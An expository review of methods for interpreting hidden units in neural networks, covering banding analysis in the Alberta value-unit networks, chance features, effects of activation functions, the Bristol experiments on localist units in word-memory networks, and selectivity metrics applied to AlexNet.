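An analyst who overlooks the narrow gap in unit 8 would treat its two lower bands as one band of 384 patterns. The connective bits in this band are 0 1 or 1 1, so the second bit is always 1. This is a valid unary feature, and it rules out the connective "not both … and". The analyst would conclude that unit 8 detects a single connective and would miss that it also separates the other two, because the definite features would not reveal the mistake.

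Drawing too many boundaries is even harder to notice. If all the patterns in a band share a property, so do all the patterns in any part of that band. If an analyst cuts the "or" band in half at random, both halves still have "or" as a definite feature, and each may gain others by chance. An analyst who judges boundaries by how many features they produce will therefore tend to make the bands too small.

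A slightly misplaced boundary can also change the result, because the definitions require perfect agreement. If one "if … then" problem falls in the "or" band, the first connective bit is 0 in 192 patterns and 1 in the remaining one. The bit is then no longer a definite feature, and the band's description changes from "or" to the vaguer "not 'not both'". An analyst could see from Gunay's diamonds that the bit only just failed, because its mean would be 0.005 and its standard deviation small.

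In *Generate Inputs Sets*, Gunay (2000) lists cluster analysis as an alternative to marking off bands by hand. One common method, k-means, assigns each input to the nearest of several centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. This makes the boundaries repeatable, but the analyst still has to choose the number of groups, and k-means will divide even a single continuous spread of activations into that many. A dip test on each proposed pair of neighbouring bands would be a useful check on either method.

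### Features that appear by chance

Small bands can have definite features even if the unit isn't responding to anything the patterns share. In a band with only two patterns, every bit either stays the same or changes from one pattern to the other, and any two bits that change are perfectly correlated. The two-pattern columns of the three-input unit were therefore bound to have definite features.

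An illustrative calculation, not taken from any published study, gives an idea of how large a band has to be before this stops being a problem. Suppose a network has 14 input bits, as the logic network does, and each bit is independent of the others and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a band of n random patterns, a given bit is constant with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is the same as 2¹⁻ⁿ. A given pair of bits correlates perfectly with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ(1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ), because the first bit has to vary and the second has to match it or oppose it throughout. There are 14 bits and 91 pairs, which gives these averages:

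| Random patterns in the band | Constant bits | Perfectly correlated pairs | Chance of at least one definite feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 98% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 5% |

A band of six patterns will almost always have something to interpret. With 12 patterns, accidental features are rare in any one band, but a network with 30 such bands would still have one or two on average. With 86 or 192 patterns, the chance of an accidental feature is negligible.

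The bits of real inputs, however, are not independent and are seldom evenly split. In the logic problems, each of the two connective bits is 1 in two thirds of the patterns. Such a bit is constant in a random band of six about 9 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for an evenly split bit. The letters also depend on each other. In all of Berkeley's examples of valid arguments, the second premise repeats one letter of the first premise and the conclusion repeats the other. If the invalid arguments do the same and both arrangements are equally common, half of the problems would have both letter matches that define band C of unit 3. Three random problems would all have them one time in eight. All 12 patterns in band B have them, which would happen by chance one time in 4,096.

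The mushroom data are harder to judge because the 8,124 descriptions come from only 23 species, an average of about 350 each. Descriptions of the same species are similar, so they are likely to produce similar activations in almost any unit. A band of 48 mushrooms could consist of one species, and every attribute that never varies within that species would then become a definite feature. The list for band H of unit 2 has more than a dozen entries, and the unit may be responding to only a few of them. Free gills and a white veil are listed for bands in both unit 2 and unit 3, which suggests that they are common in the whole set.

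Comparing each band with the rest of the training set would remove some of these doubtful features. If every mushroom in a band has a white veil but so do nearly all the mushrooms outside it, the veil is little help in understanding the unit. An analyst could also draw many random sets of the same size from the training patterns and count their definite features, which accounts for uneven and related bits without assuming independence. Random sets would not contain the clusters of similar mushrooms that a real band does, so a better comparison would be the bands of an untrained network with random weights and the same inputs. Features that appear just as often in those bands come from the similarity of the inputs and need not be a result of training.

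## Why activity falls into bands: the effect of the activation function and the inputs

An untrained network can have bands too. A dot's position in a jittered plot depends on the input, the unit's weights and bias, and its activation function, and training changes only the weights and bias. If a unit has few distinct inputs, or if its activation function maps many different net inputs to nearly the same value, the dots will form bands with almost any weights. An analyst therefore has to know what bands the inputs and activation function would produce on their own before attributing them to training.

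### Value units compared with logistic units

The value unit that Dawson and Schopflocher described in 1992 has this activation function:

G(net) = exp(−π(net − μ)²)

Here net is the net input and μ is the net input at which the unit is most active. The activation is 1 at μ and falls off equally on both sides. It is 0.5 at a distance of 0.47 from μ, 0.1 at a distance of 0.86, and below 0.01 beyond 1.21.

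The logistic function has no peak and rises much more slowly than a value unit's activation function. The net input has to grow by 4.4 to take a logistic unit's activity from 0.1 to 0.9, while a change of 0.67 is enough for a value unit.

According to *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, a chapter of the book *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, a logistic unit turns on when enough features are present, or roughly when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. It makes no appreciable difference whether that sum, the net input, is 6 or 600. A value unit responds only to particular combinations of features, because it turns on only when its net input is close to a target and turns off when the net input is too large or too small.

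### A constructed unit with three bands

A made-up unit with only two on-off inputs can reproduce the three bands of unit 8, the connective detector in the logic network. The made-up unit has μ = 0, a bias of 0.47, and weights of −0.22 and 0.59. These weights are not from the trained network, where unit 8 had twelve other inputs. The table also shows the outputs of a logistic unit and a rectifier for the same net inputs.

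| Connective | Input bits | Net input | Value unit | Logistic unit | Rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| or | 0 1 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| if … then | 1 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| not both … and | 1 0 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| (not in the problem set) | 0 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The net inputs for "if … then" and "not both" are 0.59 apart. Their activations are 0.71 apart in the value unit but 0.14 apart in the logistic unit. The logistic curve's slope is never more than one quarter, so it reduces every difference in net input to a quarter of its size or less. A logistic unit can produce gaps as wide as the value unit's only with larger weights. The value unit also narrows some gaps. "Or" and "if … then" are 0.22 apart in net input but 0.08 apart in activation, because both lie far down the side of the curve.

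The last row shows how much the plot depends on the choice of inputs. None of the 576 logic problems has the code 0 0. If some did, this unit would have a fourth band at 0.50, in the middle of what is now a wide gap.

The three activations don't determine the weights either, because every activation below 1 can come from a net input on either side of the peak. Changing the bias to −0.03 and the second weight to 1.09 gives net inputs of 1.06, 0.84 and −0.25, which produce the same three bands. But the code 0 0 would produce an activation of 1.00 instead of 0.50. Two units with identical plots can therefore respond differently to an input outside the set.

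### Detecting that two inputs agree

Because its activation function has a peak, a single value unit can detect whether two on-off inputs are equal, which a single logistic unit cannot do. For example, a value unit can have weights of 2 and −2, with its bias and μ set to zero. If the inputs are equal, the weights cancel and the activation is 1. If they differ, the net input is 2 or −2 and the activation is practically zero. The plot therefore has two bands, one for equal inputs and one for different inputs.

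With the same weights, a logistic unit has three bands, at 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, and the equal pairs (0 0 and 1 1) are in the middle one. No weights would put both equal pairs above both unequal ones. The net inputs for the equal pairs always have the same sum as those for the unequal pairs, so the equal pairs cannot both have larger net inputs than both unequal pairs. A logistic unit's activation increases with its net input, so they cannot both have larger activations either.

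This helps explain why the Alberta group looks for pairs of bits that always agree or always differ. It also suggests how unit 3 of the logic network could respond to repeated letters. Two bits can identify one of four letters. A value unit with weights of 2 and −2 on the first bits of two letters, and 4 and −4 on their second bits, has a net input of zero only if the letters are the same. The trained unit may have used different weights, but this kind of check needs only one value unit.

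### One band, two groups

The drawback of a peak is that a band can mix inputs from both sides of it. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* describes a network that seems to have such a band. Its 312 training patterns are questions such as "Who is James' father?", with 52 questions about each of six families that have identical family trees. Three of the 21 input bits give the family, and the rest give the person's place in the tree and the relationship asked about. The network has six hidden value units.

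Hidden unit 4 has four bands. The one at zero contains all the questions about families 2, 3 and 4, and each of the others contains the questions about one family:

| Band of unit 4 | Patterns | Families | Family codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (near zero) | 156 | 2, 3 and 4 | 0 1 0, 0 1 1 and 1 0 0 |
| B | 52 | 1 | 0 0 1 |
| C | 52 | 6 | 1 1 0 |
| D | 52 | 5 | 1 0 1 |

The published bands and codes imply that band A contains inputs from both sides of the peak. The codes for families 1 and 6 add up to 1 1 1, and so do those for families 3 and 4, so for any question the two pairs' net inputs must have the same total. Families 1 and 6 produce more activity, so their net inputs are closer to the peak. If the net inputs for families 3 and 4 were both above the peak, their total would be too large, and if both were below it, their total would be too small, so one must be above and the other below.

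A plot of the unit's net input, which Gunay's tools could draw, would show families 3 and 4 far apart, with the more active families between them. But the output units receive only the unit's activation, which is almost the same for both families. The net input shows which inputs the unit's weights separate, and only the separation that remains in the activation reaches the next layer.

For a logistic unit, the two plots always have the dots in the same order and differ only in spacing.

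### How many bands the inputs allow

A unit with k on-off inputs can have at most 2ᵏ different activations. With two inputs the limit is four, so the unit's plot will have gaps unless some of the values are very close, and these gaps are not evidence of learning.

A unit with more inputs is less likely to have a few clean bands by chance. Hidden unit 0 of the family network has six bands, one for each family. Its 21 inputs could give all 312 patterns different activations, so the 18 inputs that don't identify the family must have very little effect on it. The nearly equal activations for the 52 different questions about each family are better evidence of training than the gaps between the bands.

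Suppose a unit has k on-off inputs, every combination of them occurs, and the weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. An input splits the net inputs into two groups that don't overlap only if the size of its weight is greater than the combined sizes of all the other weights. The probability that some input does this is 1/(k − 1)!, where (k − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k − 1.

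| On-off inputs | Most activations possible | Chance that one input makes a clean split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 17% |
| 5 | 32 | 4% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 16,384 | About 1 in 6 billion |

Such a split would occur in half of all random three-input units, but in almost none with as many inputs as the logic network. The calculation is too strict for real training sets, which lack most possible combinations of inputs and often contain correlated bits. In the mushroom data, for instance, many bits change at once from one species to another, and together they can open a gap that no single bit could.

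### Crowding without groups

Activation functions can also crowd dots together when the net inputs have no groups. If a logistic unit's net inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, about 39 percent of its activations will be below 0.1 and another 39 percent above 0.9. A jittered plot of the activations will look dark at both ends and sparse in the middle, and a dip test will reject the hypothesis that they have a single peak.

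Most of a value unit's dots fall near zero. If its net inputs are spread evenly from 2 below the peak to 2 above it, 57 percent of its activations are below 0.1. Dots also build up slightly near 1, because the curve is almost flat at the top. If a rectifier's net inputs are spread evenly around zero, half its dots lie at exactly zero. The other half have the same spacing as their net inputs, so any gap among them was already in the net inputs.

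For this reason, a dark column at the end of the scale is weaker evidence of a group than one in the middle with empty space on both sides. Running the dip test on net inputs instead of activations avoids the problem.

### Inputs that are not on or off

The Alberta networks had binary inputs, but many networks receive continuous values, such as pixel brightness, which can fill the gaps between bands. In the constructed unit, suppose the first input is on and the second can take any value from 0 to 1. The net input can then lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.84, and the activation anywhere between 0.82 and 0.11, so the widest gap disappears.

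Inputs that are only slightly noisy do less damage. If each input stays within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, the bands become wider but remain separate:

| Connective | Activation with exact bits | Activation with inputs up to 0.1 off |
|---|---|---|
| or | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| if … then | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.16 |
| not both … and | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.91 |

The two lower bands can meet once the inputs are off by about 0.14, but the gap above them remains until the error reaches about 0.36. Blurred bands in a network with continuous inputs therefore don't imply that its units are less selective than the logic network's.

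In a network with several hidden layers, most hidden units receive continuous values even if the original inputs are bits, because their inputs are the activations of other units. How sharp their bands can be depends partly on how sharp the bands are in the previous layer.

### Bands in logistic networks

The limit of 2ᵏ is the same for every activation function, so it cannot explain why, according to Dawson and Medler, the 1995 study did not find banding to be typical of logistic networks. A likelier reason is that irrelevant weights can have little effect on a logistic unit's output. Suppose an input that has nothing to do with the task raises the net input by 1. A value unit at its peak falls from 1 to 0.04, which will usually cause an error that training has to correct. A logistic unit with a net input of 5 only rises from 0.993 to 0.998. Training can therefore leave many small, irrelevant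 weights in a logistic unit, and these would spread out any groups in the middle of the scale. This explanation is untested, but if it is correct, logistic units trained with a penalty on unnecessary weights should have clearer bands.

Berkeley and Gunay later addressed the problem in *Conducting Banding Analysis with Trained Networks of Sigmoid Units*. Sigmoid units use S-shaped activation functions such as the logistic.

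A logistic network can also be interpreted without bands. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained logistic and value unit networks, each with nine hidden units, on the logic problems. They grouped similar patterns of hidden activity and looked for the input features that each group shared. They describe one network of each type. In the logistic network, one unit detected "if … then" and "or", and another detected "if … then" and "not both … and". In the value unit network, one unit specialised in "not both … and", another responded to that connective and to "if … then", and a third had no interpretable structure.

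The results show that units of both types can be interpretable, but these groupings may not have taken much learning. The network had 14 input units, like the earlier one. If it also used the same code for the connectives, each grouping depends on a single input bit. The first connective bit is on for "if … then" and "not both", and the second is on for "or" and "if … then" and off only for "not both". A unit could make any of these distinctions with a large weight on one bit and a weight near zero on the other.

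*Artificial Neural Networks and Music* also acknowledges that value units are not essential for interpretation, and cites a 2005 study by Graham and Dawson in which logistic networks were better suited to it. Its preference for value units is based on experience with many networks, not on a proof that they must be easier to interpret.

Activation functions other than the Gaussian can also lead to interpretable units. McCaughan (1997), in *On the properties of periodic perceptrons*, studied units with a periodic activation function, which rises and falls repeatedly as the net input grows. He reports that the internal structure of such networks can be interpreted and used to extract rules. *Coarse Coding* cites this work to support the broader claim that activation functions which both rise and fall often produce regular patterns in hidden units. There seems to be no general mathematical account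 of when they do. Periodic units should also mix more groups than value units, because many widely separated net inputs give the same activation.

### Comparing bands with those of an untrained network

Drawing the same plots for a network with random weights would show most directly what training adds. The Alberta group does not appear to have published such a comparison.

The network's starting weights would make a poor comparison. In the family network, all weights and biases started between −0.1 and 0.1, and a typical question activates only five or six inputs, so almost every net input would be close to the activation function's peak and most of the dots would lie above 0.9. Compared with that plot, training would seem to have created all the structure, when much of the change could come from larger weights. It would be fairer to scale up the random weights until the net inputs vary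 as much as they do in the trained network.

We can roughly estimate what would happen then in the logic network. Suppose the net inputs of a random value unit follow a bell curve centred on the peak with a standard deviation of 2. About 190 of the 576 problems would have activations above 0.1. On an axis 600 pixels long, their dots would be less than 3 pixels apart on average, so they would look like a smear with a few accidental gaps. The other 386 dots would be crowded near zero.

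Even without training, we should therefore expect a large band near zero with no definite features, like the one in unit 3, but not three narrow columns of 192 problems each, like those in unit 8.

*Artificial Neural Networks and Music* reports similar internal structures in many networks trained separately on the same musical task, including networks that students trained in class. Each network starts from different random weights, so those weights are unlikely to be the cause of the similarity. But all the networks for a task learn from the same inputs, so we can't tell from the similarity how much is due to training and how much to the way the designers coded the problem.

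Another control is to shuffle a trained unit's weights among its inputs. If unit 8 has large weights on the two connective bits and tiny ones on the other twelve, as its narrow bands suggest, shuffling would usually move the large weights to other bits, such as one that marks a "not" and one that helps identify a letter. The new plot would probably still have a few clean bands, each with definite features. That result would show that any two large weights can produce such bands, and that the evidence that the unit has learned the task is which bits have the large weights.

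## Experiments that vary what a network is trained to do

Researchers can also change the task and record the units again to find out what training contributes to a unit's activity. From 2014 on, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues at the University of Bristol did this with jittered plots adapted from the Alberta group's. They wanted to know when training produces a localist unit, one whose activations for a single category don't overlap with its activations for anything else.

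They measured this with a selectivity score. For the letter "k", the score is the unit's lowest activation for any word with a "k" minus its highest activation for any word without one. It is 1 if the unit is fully active for every word with a "k" and inactive for all the others. On a jittered plot, a positive score is the width of the empty strip between the two groups of dots. A unit that is inactive only for words with a "k" gets a negative score.

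### Several patterns in the same units

The group expected the answer to depend on how many things a network has to keep active at once. In a distributed code, the network represents each item as a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many items. When several patterns are active in the same units, the blend can be ambiguous because other combinations of items would produce it too, a problem known as the superposition catastrophe.

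*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), a doctoral thesis from the same university, repeats an example that Frank Rosenblatt gave in 1961. A network has four units, for "triangle", "square", "upper" and "lower". A triangle at the top activates "triangle" and "upper", and a square at the bottom activates "square" and "lower". Showing both shapes together activates all four units, but so does showing a square at the top and a triangle at the bottom, so the network cannot distinguish the two scenes. A network with a separate unit for each combination of shape and position could distinguish them.

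### Networks that remember lists of words

*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), by Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis, tested this idea on networks with a short-term memory. Their 200 hidden units were recurrent, meaning they received their own previous activations along with each new input. As Martin describes the task, a network received one, three, five or seven words, one at a time, and then had to activate the output units for all of them at once, regardless of order. Each word had three letters from a 30-letter alphabet that included vowel pairs such as "ea". After training, the researchers presented single words and counted a unit as localist if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

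With a vocabulary of 30 words, many units became selective for a whole word. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, shows the plot of one that responded selectively to "cot". In the hardest condition, with seven-word lists and input patterns that overlapped heavily, 21 of the 30 words had a localist unit on average. With 300 words there were more words than hidden units, and the localist units responded to letters instead:

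| Words per list | Accuracy | Localist letter units, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

The counts rise with list length, as the superposition account predicts, but letter units remove only part of the ambiguity. The words "ban" and "cop" activate the same six letter units as "bap" and "con", "bon" and "cap", or "bop" and "can". The vocabulary contained 300 of the 1,000 possible words, which would rule out most of these alternatives for a list of two. For seven words with no letters in common, the letters can be recombined in about 25 million ways, and roughly 5,500 of those would use only words from the vocabulary. This may be one reason accuracy was so low on the longest lists.

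### New words and the size of the vocabulary

*Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), a second study by the same four researchers, added a test with words that the network had never seen. This time the network had to recall the words in order. The researchers trained it on 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words, presented one at a time or in lists of up to nine. They then recorded the activity of all 200 hidden units for all 1,000 words.

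They also changed the plot, marking familiar words with dark crosses and new words with light ones. The two groups were in separate blocks, each in alphabetical order from top to bottom, so the height of a mark carried information, unlike in an ordinary jittered plot.

In three of the four conditions the plots had no visible pattern. Only the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary had clear bands. In that network, unit 18 had a score of 0.73, with one band near 0 and another near 1, and every word in the upper band contained a "k". Another unit was more active for words containing "j", but its score was only 0.18, so the gap between those words and the rest was about a quarter as wide. Scores were above 0.1 or below −0.1 for 33 units, and for 14 letters at least one unit scored 0.5 or more. When the researchers repeated the simulations five times, localist units appeared only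 in this condition, where an average of 12.4 units scored above 0.5.

The same network recalled lists of new words almost as well as lists of familiar ones, while the one trained on lists from the small vocabulary failed almost completely on new words. The small vocabulary alone did not cause this failure, because a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time got 81 percent of new words right. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the network trained on long lists from a small vocabulary learned to resolve ambiguous blends by guessing familiar words, which leads to errors on new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar lists fit the same blend, so the network had to learn letter units.

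They checked two other explanations. The first was that harder tasks, which need more training, produce localist units whether or not patterns overlap. To test this, they trained networks with fewer and fewer hidden units, down to ten, on single words. The smallest needed 10 million trials, but none of these networks had a unit above 0.5. The second was that the result came from some peculiarity of their simulations. To test this, they reran three earlier memory networks. The two that could recall new items had 18 and 12 units above 0.5, while the one that could not had none.

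The evidence that localist units help with new words is only a correlation across training conditions. Networks trained on 300 single words also got every new word right without any localist units, so these units could help only when several words are active together.

In the 2014 study, lists from a 30-word vocabulary produced many word units, but here they produced none. The tasks differed, as the 2014 network had a separate output unit for each word, while this one had to rebuild each word from its letters, in order. Martin points out that highly selective units are therefore not necessary for recalling several familiar words.

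### Networks that see one input at a time

Localist units sometimes appear in networks that process one input at a time, which suggests that overlapping patterns are not their only cause. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, trained feed-forward networks, which have no recurrent connections, to link random input patterns to random outputs. They varied the number of patterns, the share of active inputs and the size of the hidden layer across 36 conditions, and no unit scored above 0.3. Grouping the inputs into 50 categories of ten made no difference. But Bowers reports 16 localist units among 500 hidden units when the inputs were photographs of faces and the network had to give the same output for every photograph of the same person.

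*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) followed with a systematic survey. The inputs were 500 bits long and fell into ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits that were on in all its inputs, and a third of the remaining bits were on at random. The block was a shortcut because a unit could identify the class from it alone. The standard network had 50 outputs, and each class was coded as a pattern across all of them.

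Localist units usually made up between 0 and 10 percent of the hidden layer. Their number was highest with about 1,000 hidden units, and their share with about 500. Gale and colleagues found that several changes to the inputs and outputs altered the number:

- Fewer examples per class raised it, and so did fewer active bits outside the shared block.
- Rectifier units gave slightly more than logistic ones, possibly because they learned faster and training stopped at a fixed time.
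- Giving each class its own output unit cut the number drastically.
- Switching off random bits in the shared block also cut it. According to the curve they fitted for 500 hidden units, doing this to 10 percent of the block lowers the number from about 21 to 11, and at 40 percent almost none are left.

Localist outputs led to fewer localist hidden units, though one might have expected them to encourage such units. The researchers therefore predicted that deep networks would have localist units in their middle and higher layers but not in the last hidden layer. Later work, however, found none in any hidden layer of AlexNet, a large image classifier.

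They also varied dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the hidden units at each step:

| Units switched off | Mean number of localist units | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8 to 34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4 to 29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7 to 41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15 to 57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0 to 125 |

Gale and colleagues suggest that localist units protect against this kind of noise. With 20 percent dropout, a distributed pattern loses about a fifth of its units every time, but a single localist unit is intact 80 percent of the time, and having copies of it makes it rarer for all of them to be dropped at once. The argument is weaker at 90 percent dropout. If the 74 units were shared equally among ten classes, each class would have about seven, and all seven would be off almost half the time, so the network would still have to rely heavily on other units.

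These counts depend on a low threshold, since Gale and colleagues counted any unit with a score above 0.05. The units in their two example plots have gaps of about 0.12 and 0.2. Vankov and Bowers would have counted neither unit, so their counts of zero don't necessarily conflict with the 18 units in the standard network. Units counted at this low threshold are still unlikely to be accidental, because a unit with random weights would typically vary more in activation within a class than between class averages, and so would almost never separate all 50 members of a class from the other 450 inputs.

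### An attempt to repeat the memory result

Martin reused the 2014 memory task, with the same vocabulary sizes, list lengths and number of hidden units. No unit in his trained networks scored above 0.5. The highest scores were 0.47 for a word and 0.41 for a letter, both with the small vocabulary. List length had no significant effect on the number of selective units. Letter units were common with the small vocabulary and almost absent with the large one, the reverse of the 2014 result.

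He then recorded untrained networks. The table gives the average number of selective units per 200, using lower thresholds of 0.1 for words and any gap at all for letters. All the networks in the table began with large random weights, like those in the 2014 study.

| Vocabulary | Networks | Word units | Letter units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | Trained | 40 to 45 | 25 to 28 |
| 30 words | Untrained | 35 to 42 | 22 to 29 |
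| 300 words | Trained | 1 to 8 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 300 words | Untrained | 2 to 3 | 0 |

Each range covers the four list lengths. One untrained unit scored 0.498 for a word, so even a gap of half the scale can come from the starting weights.

Martin had expected letter units to arise very rarely by chance. Each letter occurs in only three of the 30 words, and he put the odds of those three activating a unit the most or the least at about one in 2,000. But that figure is for one particular letter, and counting all 30 letters gives about three units per 200. Words that share a letter also share input bits, which makes their activations similar. Both facts help to explain why he found so many more letter units than he expected.

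However, starting weights cannot explain the earlier results with 300 words. With that many words, the untrained networks with large weights had no letter units, while the 2014 networks had 28 above a much stricter threshold. Something in the 2014 networks' training must have produced these units, possibly the need to keep several words active.

Martin's networks are good evidence that this need is not enough. He also tried LSTM units, which are recurrent units with gates that control what they store and forget. These networks recalled without error at least 98 percent of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, yet none of their units scored above 0.1 for a word. One faint sign of the original effect appeared in the networks with large starting weights and 300 words, where the number of word units rose from 1.4 with single words to 8 with seven-word lists. However, his overall tests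 found no effect of list length.

The comparison is not an exact replication. The 2014 networks ran in an older program, LENS, with its own training algorithm, and their hidden units started each list at an activation of 0.5. Martin's networks failed to learn when he combined these settings, so he used other algorithms and started the hidden units at zero. One of these differences may have favoured localist units in the original study.

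He also recorded each unit at every position in the list, whereas the earlier studies had presented only single words. With the small vocabulary, about a third of the selective units favoured the same word or letter at every position. The others became less selective or favoured something else at later positions. A jittered plot of responses to single words can therefore make a unit look like a detector for "n" when it favours that letter only at the start of a list.

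### Systematic and arbitrary classes

In a separate set of experiments, Martin varied how systematic the classes were (how much inputs in the same class resembled each other and differed from the rest). In one task, which used the MNIST handwritten digits, he made the classes for several digits arbitrary by mixing up their images, and made classes more systematic by adding four bright pixels in a place unique to each digit.

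Training on arbitrary classes lowered selectivity. When Martin mixed up eight of the ten digits, about 4,000 of the 6,500 units were most selective for one of the two digits he had left unchanged. Adding the pixels to five digits raised the average selectivity from 0.52 to 0.60, but adding them to all ten raised it only to 0.55. Martin has no firm explanation for the smaller increase.

This fits the survey by Gale and colleagues, in which damage to the shared block removed localist units, but the two results concern different quantities. Martin's averages use maximum informedness, which is the share of a class above the best cut-off minus the share of other inputs above it. A unit can score well even if some dots overlap. Systematic classes made units more selective on average, but hardly any became localist even by the loosest definition. In the experiment with added pixels, only 12 of 30,231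 units separated a class completely, and the largest gap was 0.19.

### What counts as one thing

The psychologists David Plaut and James McClelland objected in 2010 that localist theories have trouble specifying what a localist unit means. For example, unit 8 of the logic network has a separate band for each of the three connectives. The wide gap below its top band would make it localist for "not both … and", but one could also say it represents all three.

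In the Bristol experiments, the researchers chose the categories before looking for bands. They built the words from letters, so "contains a k" is a property of the inputs rather than a label someone made up after seeing a band. What a unit represents can still be unclear. Four units in the 2015 network were less active for one letter than for all the others. Each could represent that letter by being off or help to represent every other letter by being on. After removing the units one at a time, Bowers and colleagues decided not to call them localist.

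The 2014 study found two localist units for the word "jeax", with different scores. Localist theories allow duplicates, but Martin argues that the two units might just as well be parts of a distributed pattern for "jeax". Jittered plots of the separate units cannot show which interpretation is right, because they do not show how the rest of the network combines the units' activity.

### How many inputs a recording needs

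Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who record from single neurons in people, objected instead that an experiment samples few stimuli, so a neuron that seems to respond to one thing may also respond to others that nobody tried. The best-known case is a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experiment used only about 100 images, and a later estimate was that such a neuron would respond to 50 to 150 different people or objects.

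Gale and colleagues reply that an artificial network with a small data set can be tested on every input it could reasonably be expected to handle. The recordings in the 2015 study did cover all 1,000 possible words. But this holds only for words presented one at a time. Even 30 words can form more than 10 billion ordered lists of seven, and Martin found that many units change their preference within a list, so the untested lists can matter.

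Bowers gives another reply, this one about neurons. He and his colleagues recorded from a model of reading in which each of about 30,000 words has its own unit. The unit for "dog" responded most to "dog", but also responded above its resting level to similar words such as "log" and "fog". On average, a unit responded to about 50 words. A neuron that responds to 50 things could therefore still be localist if its response to one of them is always the strongest, so counting the things a neuron responds to cannot show whether it is localist.

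## Large image classifiers: plots compared with selectivity scores

The memory networks with localist units had only 200 hidden units and responded to at most 1,000 words. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, looked for similar units in AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Other researchers had reported highly selective units in image classifiers but had measured selectivity in different ways, so Gale and colleagues calculated several scores for the same units and compared the scores with jittered plots.

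### Recording AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional unit is a small filter that the network applies at many positions in the image, so it produces a map of activations. A fully connected unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before it and produces a single activation. The last fully connected layer, fc8, has one unit for each of the 1,000 classes. A final softmax step turns the outputs of fc8 into probabilities that add up to 1, and Gale and colleagues treat these probabilities as one more layer, called prob.

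The researchers ran about 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection through a ready-trained copy of the network. They kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, an average of 722 per class, and recorded 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers along with most of the units in fc8 and prob. They compared three graded scores:

- Precision is the share of the images that activate a unit most strongly that are of the same kind. It comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, who showed online workers the 60 strongest images for each unit, with only the relevant part of each image visible. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit. Gale and colleagues used the 100 strongest images instead and counted how many belonged to the most common ImageNet class.
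- Top-class selectivity is based on a ranking of all the images. Starting from the strongest, the analyst counts images until one from a different class appears, then divides the count by the number of images in the first class. A localist unit scores 100 percent.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, compares averages. It comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, who adapted it from neuroscience.

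The formula for the last score is

CCMAS = (μA − μnotA) / (μA + μnotA)

where μA is the unit's mean activation for class A, usually the class with the highest mean, and μnotA is its mean for all the other classes. If no activation is negative, the score runs from 0, when the two means are equal, to 1, when only class A activates the unit.

The scores gave very different pictures of the same hidden units:

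| Layer | Units recorded | Mean top-class selectivity | Mean precision | Mean CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 233 of 256 | Below 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.49 |
| fc6 | 2,738 of 4,096 | Below 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| fc7 | 2,239 of 4,096 | Below 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.85 |

A top-class selectivity of 0.25 percent is about two images in a class of average size. These units are close to the bottom of the scale, because the image that activates a unit most strongly always belongs to some class, which makes one the lowest possible count. Their precision is well above chance, since 100 images picked at random would usually include only two or three from the most common class. Most units in fc6 and fc7 would seem highly selective if judged by CCMAS alone, but none of the recorded hidden units was localist.

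### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit fc6.1199 had the highest precision in its layer. Of the 100 images that activated it most strongly, 95 showed Monarch butterflies, as did 59 of the top 60. Zhou and colleagues used a cut-off of 75 percent, which would make this unit a butterfly detector.

The jittered plot shows Monarchs as black squares and all other images as grey circles. The black squares appear across the whole range of activations. A histogram of the Monarchs alone peaks at zero, where 72 images, or 5.8 percent of the class, leave the unit inactive. The mean is 39.2. Gale and colleagues print examples from the bottom, middle and top of the range, and all are easy to recognise as Monarchs.

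If the 72 images with zero activation are 5.8 percent of the Monarch class, the class has about 1,240 images. The 95 Monarchs in the top 100 are then less than 8 percent of the class, and precision is calculated without the rest. The network classified all 72 zero-activation images correctly, so it can recognise a Monarch while this unit is off.

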